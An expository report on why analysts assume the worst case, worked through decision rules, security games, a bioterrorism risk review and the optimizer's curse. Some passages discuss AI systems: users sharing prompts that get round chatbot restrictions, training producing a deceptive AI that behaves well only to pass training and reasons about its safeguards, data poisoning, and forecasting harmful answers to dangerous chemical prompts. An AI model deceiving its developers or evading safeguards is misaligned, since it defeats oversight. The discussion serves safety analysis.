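# Grounds for Worst-Case Assumptions in Risk and Safety Analysis

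## What it means to assume the worst

Making a worst-case assumption means treating the worst of a stated set of possibilities as the one to expect, base decisions on or analyse. Engineers, insurers, regulators, statisticians and computer scientists all do this, often under the slogan that whatever can go wrong will, but their reasons differ and support different conclusions. For example, someone who plans for a dam to burst because saboteurs are at work on it has reason to expect a burst, while someone who plans for it because a burst would be ruinous may think it very unlikely. This report uses *ground* to mean a reason that would justify a worst-case assumption in a given situation.

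### Acts, states and losses

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well among options, has a standard vocabulary for such cases. An *act* is something a person can choose. A *state* is a way the world might be that the person does not control, and an *outcome* is what happens when a given act meets a given state. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, illustrated the terms with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the other five. Using the saucer adds a little washing-up in either state, and throwing the egg away wastes it if it was good.

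A decision problem may have no single worst case, because the worst state can differ for each act. If a cook breaks an egg into the bowl without knowing whether it is fresh, the worst case is that the egg is rotten, but if the cook throws it away, the worst case is that it was good.

A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. The *expected loss* of an act is the average of its losses across the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Many writers use utilities, which measure how good an outcome is, so they maximise the average instead of minimising it, but the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed.

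Expected utility depends on the sizes of the utilities, not only their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, against 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it at home. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. A walker who compared only the worst outcomes would carry the umbrella in both cases, because getting wet always has the lowest utility. Part of the appeal of worst-case rules is that they can be applied without probabilities or a measure of how much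 worse one outcome is than another.

### Three rules and a flood wall

Suppose a town must decide whether to build a flood wall. It expects one flood over the life of the wall, mild with probability 0.9 and severe with probability 0.1. The invented figures below are the total costs of construction and damage, in millions.

| | Mild flood (0.9) | Severe flood (0.1) | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
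|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 | **10** | 100 | 55 |
| Low wall | 12 | 50 | 15.8 | 50 | **12** |
| High wall | 40 | 45 | 40.5 | **45** | 40 |

A council that minimises expected loss builds no wall. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10 with no wall, 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 50 = 15.8 with the low wall, and 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 45 = 40.5 with the high wall.

A council that follows *maximin* ignores the probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. When outcomes are losses, as here, the same rule is called *minimax*. The largest losses are 100 with no wall, 50 with the low wall and 45 with the high one, so this council builds the high wall.

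*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best option for that state. To apply the rule, the council first finds the cheapest option for each flood, which is no wall at 0 if the flood is mild and the high wall at 45 if it is severe. It then subtracts that cost from the cost of each option in the same flood. No wall has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0 in a mild flood and 100 − 45 = 55 in a severe one. The low wall has regrets of 12 − 0 = 12 and 50 − 45 = 5, and the high wall has 40 − 0 = 40 and 45 − 45 = 0. The largest regret is 55 for no wall, 12 for the low wall and 40 for the high wall, so the council builds the low wall.

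So three councils with the same costs and the same forecast build three different things, and none of them has made a mistake in arithmetic. Compared with the low wall, the high wall costs 28 more in a mild flood and saves 5 in a severe one, and a mild flood is nine times as likely as a severe one. A council that minimised expected loss would pay for the low wall only if it put the probability of a severe flood above 12/62, about 0.19, and for the high wall only above 28/33, about 0.85. By building the high wall, the minimax council acts as if a severe flood were at least 85 per cent likely, though it may not believe this.

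### The worst of what?

In the table, the worst case was a severe flood because the table had only two columns. A worst case exists only relative to an *uncertainty set*, the set of states or probability distributions from which the analyst picks the worst. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, the founding treatise on statistical decisions, Wald (1950) assumes the statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to some class, and the analyst must have that class before applying the theory. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective, and the class contains one distribution for each possible proportion.

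Wald's worst case is therefore a worst distribution. The analyst averages the loss under each distribution in the class and then looks for the distribution with the highest average. The flood table shows how much turns on the class. Let the council be unsure of the probability of a severe flood, and have it minimise the highest expected loss over some range of probabilities:

- If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the highest expected losses are 15 with no wall, 17.7 with the low wall and 40.75 with the high wall. The council builds nothing.
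- If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.4, they are 40, 27.2 and 42, and the council builds the low wall.
- If every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed, they are 100, 50 and 45, and the high wall wins again.

The costs and the rule stayed fixed throughout. Whoever drew the range did much of the deciding.

Nor does a more frightening set always lead to more protection. Add a third state, an extreme flood that overtops any wall and does 200 of damage whatever the town has built. Total costs in that state are 200 with no wall, 212 with the low wall and 240 with the high wall, and these are now the largest losses of all three options. The minimax council, having looked at something worse than before, builds nothing. (The regret council still builds the low wall. Its regret in the extreme flood is 12, the cost of the wasted construction, no more than in the mild one.)

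Savage doubted that there is a rule for choosing the set of states. Nobody can list every possible state of the universe, so people reason about a "small world" that leaves out most distinctions, and he thought that choosing one was a matter of judgment and experience. The lack of a rule is often tolerable when calculating expected loss, because leaving out a very improbable state changes the average little unless its loss is enormous. Under minimax, however, adding or leaving out one state can reverse the answer, even if that state is very improbable.

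The same problem arises when the set contains people's opinions. Savage considered a group whose members hold different probabilities but must act together. The group chooses the act whose largest loss in any member's opinion is smallest. An opinion held by one member then has as much influence as an opinion held by everyone else, which Savage called flagrantly undemocratic. Savage supposed that in practice a single investigator would apply the rule for a whole field, including a wide range of reasonable opinions and excluding those that colleagues would agree were absurd, which gives that investigator a good deal of power.

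Professions often decide by convention what counts as the worst case. A common definition in environmental engineering is the largest release of a regulated substance from the failure of a single vessel or process line. This definition excludes an earthquake that cracks two vessels at once. A plant's neighbours may not realise that its plan for "the worst case" covers something this specific.

### Where the rules came from

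The mathematician John von Neumann worked out minimax play in 1928 for two-person games played for money, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. In Savage's account of the argument, a player who respects the opponent's intelligence minimizes the most the opponent can win. The obvious reason for this pessimism is that the opponent wants the money.

Wald applied the idea to statistics. Giocoli's history *From Wald to Savage* (2011) traces the minimax principle in Wald's work to a 1939 paper and the comparison with games to a 1945 one. How far Wald depended on von Neumann's paper is disputed, according to MacTutor, an archive of mathematicians' biographies. In Wald's game, the statistician chooses a procedure, nature chooses the true distribution, and the statistician's expected loss is nature's gain. Wald acknowledged that one can hardly say nature wants to maximise anybody's loss,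 but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, since the statistician does not know nature's choice. This claim rests only on ignorance of the probabilities and is much more guarded than the picture of a hostile universe that later readers took from it.

Reviewing Wald's book in 1951, Savage called the rule in this form ultra-pessimistic and saw no serious justification for it. According to Giocoli, his main complaint was that a decision-maker who follows Wald's version may find no amount of evidence worth acting on. The remedy was to measure loss as the gap between what an act yields in a given state and the most that any act would have yielded in that state. Decision theorists now call this gap regret.

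The flood table illustrates this. Suppose the council gets a free forecast that is right 99 times in 100, whichever flood is coming, and considers building the high wall only when the forecast is severe. This plan costs an average of 0.99 × 45 + 0.01 × 100 = 45.55 if the flood is severe and 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 if it is mild. Always building the high wall costs 45 and 40. A minimax council ignores the forecast because 45 is less than 45.55, giving up a saving of 39.6 in a mild flood to avoid an extra 0.55 in a severe one. A council that minimizes its maximum regret uses the forecast, because that plan's regret is at most 0.55, while always building the high wall has a regret of 40 in a mild flood. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) soon compared several such criteria by the axioms each satisfies.

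### Expecting, deciding and working

The phrase "assume the worst" covers at least three activities. A person may *expect* the bad outcome, giving it a high probability. A person may *decide* as if it will happen, whatever its probability, as the minimax council does. Or a person may *analyse* the bad case, or work on it, without believing it will happen or basing a decision on it.

Cryptographers are the clearest example of people who plan for the worst case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay on why AI safety researchers so often assume the worst, Shlegeris (2021) imagines someone objecting that an eavesdropper is probably not reading every message. The cryptographer can agree and still assume that the eavesdropper reads everything, because a method that keeps messages private from a constant eavesdropper will also keep them private from an occasional one.

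The essay ends with a proposal by Mary Phuong to split the subject into two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly because they in fact will, and when they should focus their efforts on worlds where things go badly. Answering the first means describing the distribution of outcomes. People can then decide where in that distribution to intervene, and they can choose to focus on an outcome that everyone agrees is unlikely.

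Phuong's division is useful, but it has no obvious place for the minimax council, which has adopted a rule for choosing without predicting a severe flood or setting out to study one. Decision theorists have mostly argued about rules of this sort, so we need a separate question about decisions: when should people choose as if things will go badly, whatever they believe will happen?

Evidence that the worst case is unlikely affects each activity differently. If a hydrologist shows that only one flood in ten is severe, this refutes a council's expectation of a severe flood. A council that chose the high wall by minimax can accept the figure and keep its wall, but it should now explain why it sets aside a known probability. An engineer who is testing which designs withstand the severe flood has no reason to stop.

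A worst-case assumption could rest on any of seven grounds. An adversary may be searching for the weak point. There may be so many ways or chances to fail that some failure becomes likely. Rare losses may be large enough to dominate the total. The probabilities may be unknown, or future conditions may differ from those that produced the data. One kind of error may do far more harm than the other. The worst case may also simply be easier to analyse, or a better place to direct effort.

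## When an adversary looks for the weak point

An *adversary* is a person or system, such as a burglar, that chooses among possible failures to further its own aim and can respond to defences. If a shopkeeper bars the front door, a burglar becomes more likely to try the back, so an earlier estimate of the chance of a break-in at the back may no longer hold. An earthquake is not an adversary, because strengthening a city's school does not make an earthquake more likely to strike the hospital. An engineer can therefore estimate the earthquake hazard at each building before deciding what to strengthen.

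When a capable adversary is at work, people have reason to expect the bad outcome, not just plan for it, because a failure that would almost never happen by accident can be close to certain once someone is looking for it.

### A thousand entry points

Suppose a computer network has 1,000 entry points, of which 10 are weak. A random event that strikes one entry point has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a weak one. An adversary who can test 500 entry points gets in by finding any of the 10. If the adversary doesn't know where the weak points are and picks 500 entry points at random, the probability of missing all 10 is about 0.0009 (500/1,000 × 499/999 × … × 491/991), so the adversary gets in about 99.9 per cent of the time.

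The table gives the chance of a break-in as the owner repairs weak points.

| Weak points left | Random event | Adversary with 500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Repairing nine of the ten cuts the random risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but the adversary still succeeds half the time. Each repair lowers the random risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The first repair lowers the adversary's chance of success by about the same amount, but the last lowers it by 50 percentage points.

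An adversary changes how the owner should spend money. Suppose a break-in costs 1,000,000 and each repair costs 10,000. If the only threat is one random event, all ten repairs cost 100,000 and save an expected 10,000, so the owner should make none. Against the adversary, the same ten repairs save about 999,000, so the owner should make them all. Making only five would cost 50,000 and save about 30,000, which is worse than making none.

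The adversary in this example searches blindly, but one who understands the system can do far more. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, that is only one in 10^2300, so neither a tester nor an adversary trying a billion random inputs a second would find one before the end of the universe. But someone who studies the program may be able to work out which inputs will break it. The security expert in the dialogue adds that the selection of unusual inputs matters more than hostility, so selection without hostile intent can do similar damage.

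### One guard and two sites

A defender who cannot close every weak point has to divide the available protection among them. Suppose one guard must cover two sites, and the adversary can attack only one. An attack on an unguarded site causes a loss of 3 at the first site or 1 at the second, and an attack on a guarded site causes no loss. The adversary attacks whichever site is unguarded, so the loss is 1 if the guard always stands at the first site and 3 if the guard always stands at the second.

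The guard can do better by being unpredictable. Let the guard stand at the first site with probability *p*, choosing afresh each night, so that an adversary may know *p* but not where the guard is tonight. An attack on the first site then has an expected loss of 3(1 − *p*), and an attack on the second has an expected loss of *p*. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

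3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 3/4.

The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site the adversary attacks. No other schedule guarantees less, because an adversary who attacks the first site a quarter of the time and the second three-quarters of the time causes an expected loss of 0.75 wherever the guard is. The loss is 3 × 1/4 when the guard is at the second site and 1 × 3/4 when the guard is at the first.

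The guard might face accidental fires instead of an adversary, and be able to put them out on the spot. According to records, 10 per cent of fires start at the first site and 90 per cent at the second, whatever the guard's habits. A guard who keeps to the minimax schedule has an expected loss per fire of 0.1 × 3 × 1/4 = 0.075 at the first site and 0.9 × 1 × 3/4 = 0.675 at the second, or 0.75 in total. A guard who always stood at the second site would have an expected loss of only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so treating the fires as an adversary makes the expected loss two and a half times as large as it needs to be.

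An arsonist who noticed that the guard never left the second site would burn down the first. Suppose the guard thinks there is a probability *a* that the next fire will be the work of an arsonist who knows the schedule. Always standing at the second site then has an expected loss of 3*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*), which is less than the minimax schedule's 0.75 if *a* is below 1/6. The guard should therefore stay at the second site if *a* is below 1/6 and use the minimax schedule if it is above. A compromise between the two schedules is never better than both, because the expected loss changes linearly between them. The guard needs more than a bare possibility of an adversary to justify planning for one, but does not need to be certain.

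### What the attacker wants

The minimax guard assumed that the adversary wanted to cause the greatest loss, but real attackers usually have their own goals. Suppose the second site is a famous monument, and the attacker values a successful attack at 3 there and only 1 at the first site, the reverse of the defender's losses.

The attacker now expects to gain 1 − *p* at the first site and 3*p* at the second, and so prefers the second whenever *p* is above 1/4. If the guard is at the first site slightly more than a quarter of the time, the attacker chooses the second site, where the guard is present almost three-quarters of the time, and the expected loss is just over 0.25. The minimax guard also draws the attack to the second site but is there only a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.75. Because the minimax guard plans for the worst attack, it spends more time at the first site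 than is needed to deter this attacker from going there.

Game theorists call this kind of problem a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and then responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2011) describes two systems that used such games to schedule real patrols. ARMOR scheduled checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigned armed marshals to commercial flights. The attacker's aims were not the exact opposite of the defender's in either case. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

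In one of their examples, a single guard can cover one of three targets. The attacker likes all three equally and wants only to avoid capture, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from a capture at the first, second or third target. A defender who maximises its worst-case expected gain covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The first target gets the most cover because a capture there is worth least, so an attacker trying to minimise the defender's gain would otherwise go there. But the actual attacker goes to the third target, which has the least cover, and escapes 9 times in 11. The defender's expected gain is 3 × 2/11, or about 0.55. If the defender instead covers all three almost equally, with slightly less cover at the third, the attacker still chooses the third but escapes only about two times in three, and the defender's expected gain is nearly 1.

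An attacker and a defender can share some interests. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that if an attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily defended target to an undefended one of little value to the defender, both sides may be better off. That cannot happen in the games played for money for which von Neumann devised minimax, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

All this depends on knowing what the attacker wants. If the guard with the monument has misjudged and the attacker wants to do the most damage, standing at the first site only a quarter of the time gives an expected loss of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. Under the minimax schedule, the expected loss is never more than 0.75. The schedule is best understood as insurance against misjudging the attacker's aims, and it is worth less when the intelligence about those aims is better.

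Attackers may also be unable to watch the defender's schedule before they act. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this often makes no difference to the defender. If the attacker strikes one target and a patrol can always skip targets on its route, the best schedule against an observant attacker is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The airport patrols meet that condition. Air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours, though the two strategies very rarely differed in simulations. They differed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets.

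Assuming that an adversary will find every weak point means assuming that the adversary has the time and skill to look. The network's intruder could test 500 entry points. An intruder who can test only 10 gets in about 9.6 per cent of the time when 10 entry points are weak, and 1 per cent of the time after nine of those are repaired, so the repairs work almost as well as they do against random events. An intruder who can test only one is no more dangerous than a random event. An alarm that locks out anyone who makes a few failed attempts can therefore do more good than most of the repairs, provided the intruder cannot get round it.

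### The 2008 review of bioterrorism risk

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with each. DHS based the method on studies of nuclear reactor safety. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), a chapter of a review that DHS had requested, the model divided an attack into 17 stages, including the choice of target, the production of the agent and the detection of the release. Experts supplied probabilities for what would happen at each stage, for terrorists' decisions as well as the government's. The model multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the probability of a complete scenario, and one agent had 192,928 scenarios.

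Experts can reasonably estimate the probability that a valve will stick, because it does not stick more often when engineers stop watching it. Terrorists, however, can choose their actions in response to the defences they see. In its review of a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) risk assessment, the National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should work out what terrorists are likely to do from what they want and what they can see of the defences. The review committee also found mathematical errors and needless complexity in the assessment, and advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected it.

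Five committee members restated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), using the attacks of September 11, 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The illustration is vivid but a little unfair, because any detailed scenario has a small probability, and a sound model can still reach a large total by adding up many scenarios. The method's more serious fault is that its probabilities stay fixed when the defences change, so the model cannot show an attack moving from a target that the government has just protected to one it has not.

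In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) showed that an estimate can become wrong because terrorists learn of it. Suppose terrorists see an expert ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. They avoid the top two because the government will have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because these will probably fail, and carry out the third. Whichever attacks the experts rank as most likely then have zero probability. If the terrorists are instead unsure what will work and copy whichever attack the government thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true.

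Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The government can concentrate its defence on one attack, which would cut the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or spread it across both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. An attacker who knows only the two percentages will choose B, so the government should concentrate on B, which saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Spreading the defence would save an expected 480,000.

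Now suppose the attacker finds out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it; otherwise the attacker uses A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but spreading the defence now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The best defence has changed because of what the attacker will learn later, even though the government's own information is the same in both cases. Since a defender often cannot know what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that remain possible and minimising the largest expected loss over that uncertainty set.

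In a response to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied its probabilities had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning. It also objected that the committee's alternative models amounted to "worst-case based planning" because they assumed that terrorists would know which choices would cause the most deaths. DHS argued that a biological attack has many complex steps, and that even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the result. It said a realistic model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect.

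DHS was right about that, and it is the same objection that security games raise against maximin. But it answers only half of the criticism. An analyst's probability may be a fair summary of what terrorists would do against today's defences. A government that is deciding whether to buy a vaccine needs to know what they would do after it has bought one, and for that it needs either a model of their choices or a fresh set of probabilities for every defence it is considering. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, took the latter course. They gave the attacker's choices probabilities that depend on the defence, without assuming that the attacker chooses perfectly. (Von Winterfeldt had helped write the expert opinion that DHS attached to its reply.)

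The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation criticised DHS's assessments for being too close to worst-case planning. It thought they emphasised high-consequence scenarios and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions and abilities.

### Attacking a system to test it

Developers often use an adversary's methods themselves, hiring people or writing programs to search a product for inputs that make it fail. This *adversarial testing* works well for finding failures but poorly for estimating how often they will occur.

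Suppose a tester searches the network with 1,000 entry points and stops at the first weak one. With up to 500 tests, the tester has a 99.9 per cent chance of success if ten entry points are weak and a 50 per cent chance if only one is. If the owner initially thought these two cases equally likely, a successful search should make ten weak points seem only about twice as likely as one, although a randomly chosen entry point is ten times as likely to be weak in the first case. The owner has to sample ordinary use to estimate how often it will hit a weak point.

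It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of treating a good safety record among people who mean no harm as strong evidence of security. If 3,000 random uses produce no failure, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one use in 1,000 will fail. But at a rate of one in 1,000, the adversary with 500 tests still gets in half the time.

Whether a failure found in testing matters in practice depends on whether anyone will look for it once the product is in use. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised this question about their own field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). At the time, many researchers were studying changes to images that were too small for people to notice but made a classifier mislabel the image. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a system this way, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a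 stop sign can knock the sign over. They urged researchers to specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do before claiming that a defence improves security.

That was a fair criticism of a field with few real attackers to study. Since then, many chatbot users have begun looking for prompts that get round the chatbot's restrictions, and they have no reason to keep their changes small. They can also share what they find, so a prompt that took one person a week to discover may be in common use the next day. A failure in a public chatbot is therefore worth fixing even if it takes a long search to find.

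### Security mindset and AI training

Security experts use the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier contrasts it with ordinary engineering, where people think about how to make things work. His example is SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier heard about it, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police.

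Yudkowsky thinks imagining attacks is the easier half of the skill. In the MIRI dialogue he calls it "ordinary paranoia" and uses a file of passwords to show what it lacks. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Someone with a security mindset has the computer store only a scrambled version of each password, which it can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. The system then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

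Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. If a system would become dangerous by improving itself too much overnight, its designers should build it to stop after a set amount of progress and wait for a person to approve more, rather than try to guess how fast it will improve. More generally, they should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, however confident they are that it will find nothing. Removing an unnecessary assumption is worthwhile even if nobody is trying to exploit it, so this argument goes beyond the case for expecting an attack.

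Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that training an AI to have good values is unlike computer security because there is usually no opponent. A security measure that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt, but a training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 per cent of the time will keep doing so, because the training algorithm does not change to defeat it. Pope accepts that users attack AI systems after release, and that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would itself be an adversary. He argues, however, that the possibility of such an AI does not make today's training process adversarial.

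This is the right test because it checks whether the chance of failure depends on the defence. The result, though, depends on what the 99 per cent refers to. Pope means 99 per cent of attempts to train an AI. If the figure meant that a finished AI behaves well on 99 per cent of inputs, users would look for the other 1 per cent, and the comparison with computer security would hold after all.

Critics replied that training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Training involves no deliberate deception, but the program it finds may score well in ways its developers did not intend, and may then reason about the safeguards around it. On this view, developers need a security mindset earlier than Pope allows, when they choose what to train for, because most choices would produce an AI with the wrong aims. Pope thinks that much less likely, citing large pretrained models'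 success at learning what people mean from limited instructions.

The two sides agree that the training algorithm is not an opponent and that a misaligned AI would be. They disagree about how often training produces a misaligned AI, which a worst-case assumption cannot establish.

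## When there are many ways or many chances to fail

Most failures happen without an adversary. Seeds fail to sprout and building projects run late even though everyone involved wants them to succeed. People can still have good reason to expect failure, and the simplest is that failure is common.

### How common is failure?

If nine in ten seeds in an old packet are dead, a gardener who plants one should expect nothing to come up. That expectation depends on how often the seeds fail, which the gardener can test by sowing twenty in a tray. If twelve sprout, the nine-in-ten figure was almost certainly wrong.

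Partial improvements help more here than against an adversary. If the packet holds 100 seeds and the gardener removes 45 of the 90 dead ones, the chance that a random seed is alive rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

Shlegeris draws this distinction for AI training in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Some researchers argue that there are more ways for training to produce a deceptive AI, which behaves well only to get through training, than a trustworthy one. This argument is about what training usually produces, so researchers who rely on it have to disagree with a critic who calls the danger far-fetched, and defend an estimate of how common bad AIs are. Someone facing an adversary can agree that bad cases are rare and still expect one.

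The number of ways a process can fail does not determine how often it fails, however. Nearly every string of ten letters is gibberish, but hardly any of the ten-letter words in a newspaper are, because writers do not pick letters at random. Having more ways to go wrong than right is a reason to expect failure only if each way is roughly equally likely, or if someone has measured how likely each one is.

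### Small chances add up

Failure can also be likely when each way of failing is rare. Suppose a project has *n* failure modes, or ways to fail, each with probability *p*, and that they are independent, so that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely. The project escapes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

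If a system has 100 independent failure modes, each with a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The same formula applies to repeated use of one product. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each use has only about 1 chance in 1,000 of appearing in a test of 1,000 uses. Over ten million uses it is almost certain to appear, with only about 1 chance in 22,000 that it does not.

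This is a reason to expect some failure, but not any particular one. On average, one of the 100 failure modes will occur, and the chance that all of them will is 1 in 10^200. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison the data. But there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible, so he thinks preventing them is worth some people's time. If 100 such failures each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring, preventing 50 of them would cut the chance of at least one failure from 63 to 39 per cent.

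The chance of at least one failure depends heavily on *p*, the probability of each failure mode. It is under 10 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and over 99 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent. Few people can tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent by judgement alone, so a long list of imagined failures proves little without data on some of them.

It also depends on whether the failures are independent. In every row of this table, each of the 100 failure modes has a probability of 1 per cent.

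| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Exactly one occurs on every job | 100% |
| They are independent | 63% |
| They occur only on the one job in ten that goes to a careless contractor, where each has a 10% chance | 10% |
| They all occur together or not at all | 1% |

If the average stays at one failure per job but failures tend to occur together, more jobs have none, and the unlucky jobs have many at once. This helps a client for whom one fault is as bad as ten, but it hurts anyone who relies on backups. If two pumps each fail 1 per cent of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but once in 100 if every failure is caused by a flood that disables both.

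### Forecasting a model's worst response

A company releasing a language model has to add up small chances of failure that differ from prompt to prompt. Its testers may try a few thousand prompts, while its users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

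Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. Testers can measure it for every prompt, even if they never see a harmful answer. If users send *n* prompts once each, and the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

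To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores, those of the most dangerous prompts in the test, to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times as rare. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10^−2.7, and one in 100,000 at least 10^−1.8, or about 1 in 60.

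In the main experiment, the prompts asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In 72 per cent of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that the remaining forecasts missed by a factor of thousands.

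The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time and was off by a factor of about 250 on average. To reduce computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A smaller, more realistic test sampled whole answers. There, the forecasts were right three times in four about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

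Such a forecast can be low, unlike a worst-case assumption, so a developer can use it to decide which dangers to deal with first. But the experiments extended the trend at most a thousandfold, much less than a company with billions of prompts would need. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover users who change their prompts after each refusal.

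### The best of a hundred estimates

People who choose the best-looking of many options have many chances to be misled. Suppose a company compares 100 designs, each worth 50. Each estimate is unbiased, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the company will estimate the best-looking design at about 75, even though it is worth only 50.

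Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If the options are equally good and the estimation errors follow a bell curve, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect occurs without either assumption. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error averages zero.

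The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to an error in their simulation. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together, and choosing the highest adds little bias.

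The company may still have chosen correctly even though the estimate is too optimistic, as Gelman (2026) points out in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. But the choice can be wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others, because the least reliable ones are the most likely to come out far too high.

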